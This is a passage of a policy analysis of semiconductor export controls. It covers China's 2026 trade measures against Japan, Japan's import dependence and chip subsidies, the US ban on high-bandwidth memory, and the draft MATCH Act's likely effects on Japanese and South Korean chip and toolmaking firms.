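On 26 May 2023, three days after Tokyo issued the rules, China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, told Nishimura that they were a "wrongdoing" and urged Japan to stop, DIGITIMES reported. In July China announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Coverage on Nordot at the time described the curbs as apparent retaliation for the American controls. China also banned Japanese seafood that August, but it cited the release of water from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. None of these was a clear penalty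 for the equipment rules, so the evidence so far supports Suzuki's view.

China's 2026 measures are much harsher. On 29 June, China imposed export controls on 40 Japanese entities, according to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026). Twenty of them, including several divisions of Mitsubishi Corporation, can no longer buy Chinese-made goods with both civilian and military uses, even from a seller outside China. The other 20, including divisions of Fujitsu and Komatsu, went on a watch list. Their Chinese suppliers need special licences and written pledges that the goods will not serve military purposes. China had listed 40 other Japanese companies in the same way in February.

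On 8 September China imposed customs deposits on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to lay thin films on chips. Importers must pay up to 99.2% of a shipment's value, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade used in chip factories. The deposits are provisional, pending the result of an anti-dumping investigation.

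These measures stem from a dispute that began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Beijing said that the June listings were a response to Japan's "remilitarization", and its official complaint about the chemical is unfair pricing. The measures therefore do not show that China is punishing Japan for its chip controls.

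The measures of 2026 do fit Suzuki's broader claim that Chinese coercion does not depend on export controls. Japan had stopped short of full alignment with the US, but this did not spare it once it fell out with China over Taiwan. But the measures weaken his suggestion that companies need not worry much. Japanese companies were evidently already worried about both Chinese and American restrictions in 2024. In a survey that year by the consultancy KPMG, cited by Armstrong and colleagues, 58.2% of Japanese firms named tighter Chinese trade rules as a prominent risk, and 57.3% named tighter American restrictions on China.

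### Paying for insurance

China's power to hurt Japan comes largely from Japan's dependence on Chinese imports, which economic security policy has done little to reduce. Armstrong and colleagues cite trade ministry figures covering 4,344 products. China supplies at least half of Japan's imports of 1,406 of these products, while the United States depends on China to that degree for 567 and Germany for 221. China supplies 99.4% of Japan's laptop imports.

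Japan's experience with rare earths shows how hard it is to reduce dependence on China. Japan bought more than 95% of its supply from China before the 2010 dispute and cut that share to about 50% within two years, but it then climbed back above 70% because Chinese supplies were cheap. Armstrong also argues that the 2010 embargo may not have been the plain act of coercion that Japanese policymakers remember, because China had already been restricting rare earth exports before the collision at sea.

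He compares economic security measures, including export controls, to insurance, because they cost money in ordinary times but offer protection in a crisis. He asks whether the "premiums" will rise, but his paper, a policy review, does not estimate them. The trade studies suggest that Japan's 2023 controls cost it little. Matching the American rules on servicing and older equipment would cost more, because much of the remaining Chinese business is in those areas. The protection is also uncertain, since export controls do not reduce Japan's dependence on Chinese imports. Armstrong would put more effort into defending multilateral trade rules, which he says gave Japan and Australia a way out of past disputes with China.

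Tokyo is also spending heavily on chip production at home. Akabane, whose 2026 assessment deals mainly with these subsidies, puts them at about ¥1.2 trillion for two TSMC factories in Kumamoto and ¥1.7 trillion for Rapidus, a start-up that aims to make 2-nanometre chips by 2027. He judges the Kumamoto project a success in security terms because it supplies Japanese carmakers and other manufacturers with chips they already use. He thinks Rapidus does less for Japan's security because almost no Japanese industry uses chips that advanced and the company's main customers will probably be American.

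Akabane hopes self-driving cars will create a Japanese market for such chips over the next decade. Until they do, Rapidus will need good access to the United States, which gives Tokyo one more reason to avoid a break with Washington over China.

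## The HBM ban and the MATCH Act: would alignment help Chinese chipmakers?

An export control affects an allied company differently depending on whether the company sells to Chinese chipmakers or competes with them. The December 2024 US ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stopped South Korean memory makers from selling it to Chinese customers. The MATCH Act would keep chipmaking machines, many of them Japanese, from their Chinese rivals.

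### The ban on high-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rule defines the banned memory by its bandwidth density, the data a stack can move each second divided by the stack's area. Exporters need a licence to send China any stack above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second and measures 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. The Bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. A narrow exception covers some slower stacks shipped to packaging plants.

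The HBM ban applies to Samsung and SK hynix under the foreign direct product rule because their plants in South Korea use American machines. A matching South Korean law would therefore have changed very little about what China can buy, so alignment on HBM is mostly a diplomatic question.

HBM already mounted on an AI processor follows the rules for the processor, which leaves a second route into China. Washington still allows sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which carries HBM, case by case. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Little of the newest South Korean memory can now be reaching China legally. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill moving through Congress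 alongside the MATCH Act, would also bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

The Bureau did distinguish between allies in the equipment rules of the same package. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own equipment controls, and a number of other countries, mostly European, but not South Korea. A South Korean toolmaker may therefore need an American licence for a sale that a Japanese competitor clears with its own ministry. The exemption is the clearest practical reward either country has received for adopting controls.

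In 2023, KIEP had already said that US controls could both slow Chinese competitors and reduce demand for HBM. The lost demand costs South Korean firms little as long as AI companies elsewhere buy all the HBM those firms can make. It would cost them more later if Chinese designers of AI processors adapted their products to Chinese memory and had no reason to switch back.

### What the MATCH Act would require

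The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Its backers then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That month, senators planned to add the MATCH Act to the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate version (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

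The two chambers still have to pass a single text. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal says Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and that congressional leaders had not yet released the combined defence bill on 4 December. The leaders aim to hold the final vote before the year-end recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

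Two earlier texts show the options negotiators have been choosing between. The first is the bill as drafted for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The second is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version that Baumgartner (2026) offered in June for the House defence bill.

| | Draft of March 2026 | Defence bill amendment of June 2026 |
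|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales to covered fabs | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Denied | Needs a licence |
| Chinese companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, all Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US controls already apply, and all Chinese toolmakers |
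| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

CXMT and YMTC are China's leading makers of DRAM and NAND, respectively. Both texts also cover any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips. The version Faisal describes for the final defence bill combines the shorter 150-day deadline with the milder servicing rule.

The bill also restricts sales of "chokepoint" machines to any buyer in China. These are machines that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at comparable quality. The June text automatically includes the main categories of equipment on the US control list and another class of lithography machine. It also directs officials to consider components such as lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

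FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, supports these countrywide limits because China can get around a ban on named companies by buying through front companies. It also complains that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the most important part of the bill is matching Dutch and Japanese controls to American ones.

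If a Japanese company sells etching machines to CXMT and Tokyo does nothing, the US Commerce Department has to bring the sale under American law once the deadline passes. It can claim jurisdiction over any machine that has American content or contains a chip designed or made using American technology, which covers almost any modern machine. Or it can restrict what American parts may be used for, so the toolmaker has to comply to keep its suppliers. The June text also mentions removing allies' existing licence exemptions, which would put at risk the one Japan received as a reward in December 2024.

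If Tokyo adopts equal controls, Washington may lift its own from Japanese exports, and the company deals with Japan's trade ministry again. But American officials must keep monitoring Japan's controls, and must reimpose the American ones within 60 days if they decide that Japan has materially weakened its own, including through the way it handles licences. An aligned Japan would run its own licensing system only as long as Washington approved of the results, which would give it less say in the rules than Kazuto Suzuki wanted.

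The timetable is tight as well. In 2023 Japan took almost six months to bring rules into force after reaching an understanding with Washington. It could probably add machines to its export control list within 150 days, but restrictions on Japanese engineers abroad would need the Diet's approval.

South Korea might have to act too, because the bill applies to any friendly country that produces chokepoint equipment. Seoul would face the same deadline if South Korean toolmakers make even one type of machine on the list.

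### The exemption for South Korean fabs

Both texts exempt a fab in China if it exists on the day the bill becomes law and a company from outside China, Russia and the other listed countries continues to own and run it. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian appear to qualify. That would put them in an unusually good position, because their Chinese rivals' plants would not be exempt.

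But the exemption applies only to the bill's new controls, so the plants would still depend on the annual US licences that exclude expansion and upgrades. It does not cover new plants, and the June text does not settle whether the empty cleanroom at Dalian counts as an existing one. The ownership condition also makes it harder to leave China. If SK hynix sold Wuxi to a Chinese company, the plant would lose its exemption, and a buyer would presumably pay less for a fab that could no longer import machines.

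South Korea's business press has covered both sides of this. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, expects the bill to make it harder for Samsung and SK hynix to expand their Chinese plants or move them to newer processes, and treats the exemption as decisive. The article also reports the view that the bill would help the two companies in the long run by slowing Chinese memory makers' technical progress and price-cutting.

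### Would Chinese toolmakers take the sales?

The usual objection to alignment is that it creates competitors. If controls remove foreign suppliers, Chinese chipmakers have to buy from Chinese toolmakers, who use the income and experience to improve their machines and eventually sell them abroad. ASML has argued that a forced blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking and backfire, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which relays DIGITIMES. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, but the argument could still be right.

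Chinese buyers are switching, as the recent fall in Japanese toolmakers' sales suggests. But Beijing would be unlikely to drop its domestic-equipment quota for new production lines if Tokyo refused to align, so Japan is going to lose some of its Chinese sales whether or not it aligns. The market-share argument is strongest for sales where a Chinese fab would still prefer a Japanese machine and is free to buy one.

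The bill's definition of a chokepoint is meant to address this. If China cannot make a comparable machine in volume, a Chinese company cannot simply take the order after a ban, though the first one to build such a machine would earn a great deal. The June text weakens this test by keeping machines in the main control-list categories covered even if China learns to make them. A Japanese company could then be shut out of a market that Chinese competitors were already able to supply. The March draft reduced this risk by letting officials remove most such machines from the list.

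The bill is also meant to stop Chinese toolmakers from improving. It treats their factories as covered facilities, which would cut them off from foreign components such as lasers and optics. This is supporters' best answer to ASML. Whether it would work depends on how soon Chinese firms could make the components themselves, which the restrictions would also give them an incentive to do.

The 150-day deadline would also give Chinese fabs another chance to stock up on machines, as they probably did in 2023, a risk noted in the bill. Japanese toolmakers could have one last good year in China before the controls took effect. The machines would then help Chinese chipmakers for some of the following years, though they would gradually become less reliable without foreign servicing.

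Winning foreign customers is the hardest step for Chinese toolmakers, because a chipmaker takes a large risk when it puts an unproven machine on a production line. Their first may be foreign-owned fabs in China. Samsung and SK hynix have an obvious reason to try Chinese machines there while their annual licences limit what they can import from the United States. If those fabs do become the first foreign customers, American limits on allied fabs would do more than the controls on CXMT to bring Chinese toolmakers into the world market.

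### Memory makers and toolmakers

South Korea's memory makers are better protected than South Korean or Japanese toolmakers. Samsung and SK hynix hold more than 70% of the DRAM market, and the American company Micron holds most of the rest, which leaves a small share for China's CXMT. In NAND, the two Korean companies hold about half the market, so China's YMTC could have a larger share, though it also competes with Micron, Japan's Kioxia and others. These figures limit how big the two Chinese companies can be now, but are a poor guide to how fast either could grow, which depends more on the machines it can get.

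To make HBM, a company has to produce advanced DRAM, drill thousands of tiny vertical connections through each chip and stack the chips. The March draft of the MATCH Act named the machines that etch and fill those connections. It also named cryogenic etch tools, which cut the deep, narrow holes that NAND needs as it gains layers. These provisions were evidently aimed at CXMT and YMTC. The June text no longer names these tools and relies on the control-list categories instead.

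The two American measures therefore have opposite effects on CXMT. The HBM ban gives it a group of Chinese customers who cannot legally buy from SK hynix, which is the situation critics of the controls warn about. Equipment controls limit CXMT's ability to supply those customers. South Korean memory makers already bear the cost of the HBM ban, and whether they benefit from the equipment controls depends largely on the Japanese and Dutch companies that supply the machines. South Korea's memory industry thus has more to gain from Japanese alignment than Japan does.

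Toolmakers would mostly lose from the bill. JPMorgan estimates that it could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉, who also lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies exposed. That is about half of ASML's current revenue from China. Tokyo Electron gets about 35% of its revenue from China, so a proportional loss would cost it around 17% of its total revenue. This comparison is rough because ASML sells lithography machines and Tokyo Electron mostly sells other types, but it suggests that Japan's largest toolmaker has at least as much at stake as ASML, which has dominated the debate. For South Korean toolmakers, any losses from the bill would add to the Chinese sales they lost after 2022.

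European governments have led the open resistance to the MATCH Act. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition on 30 November, and that the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". In South Korea's trade press, *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (이, 2026) described the bill as an attempt to force limits on allies' sales and maintenance work.

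South Korea has less commercial reason than the Netherlands to object, since its largest chip companies might profit from the bill. Japan's commercial interests are closer to those of the Netherlands, but it is also in a dispute with China over Taiwan and relies on American forces for its defence. Both governments would still have to accept the principle that Washington may take over an ally's export policy after 150 days. According to 葉, a senior European official said that when the Europeans complained, the White House told them the bill was Congress's initiative. That leaves allies with nobody in the administration to negotiate with until the 150 days have begun.
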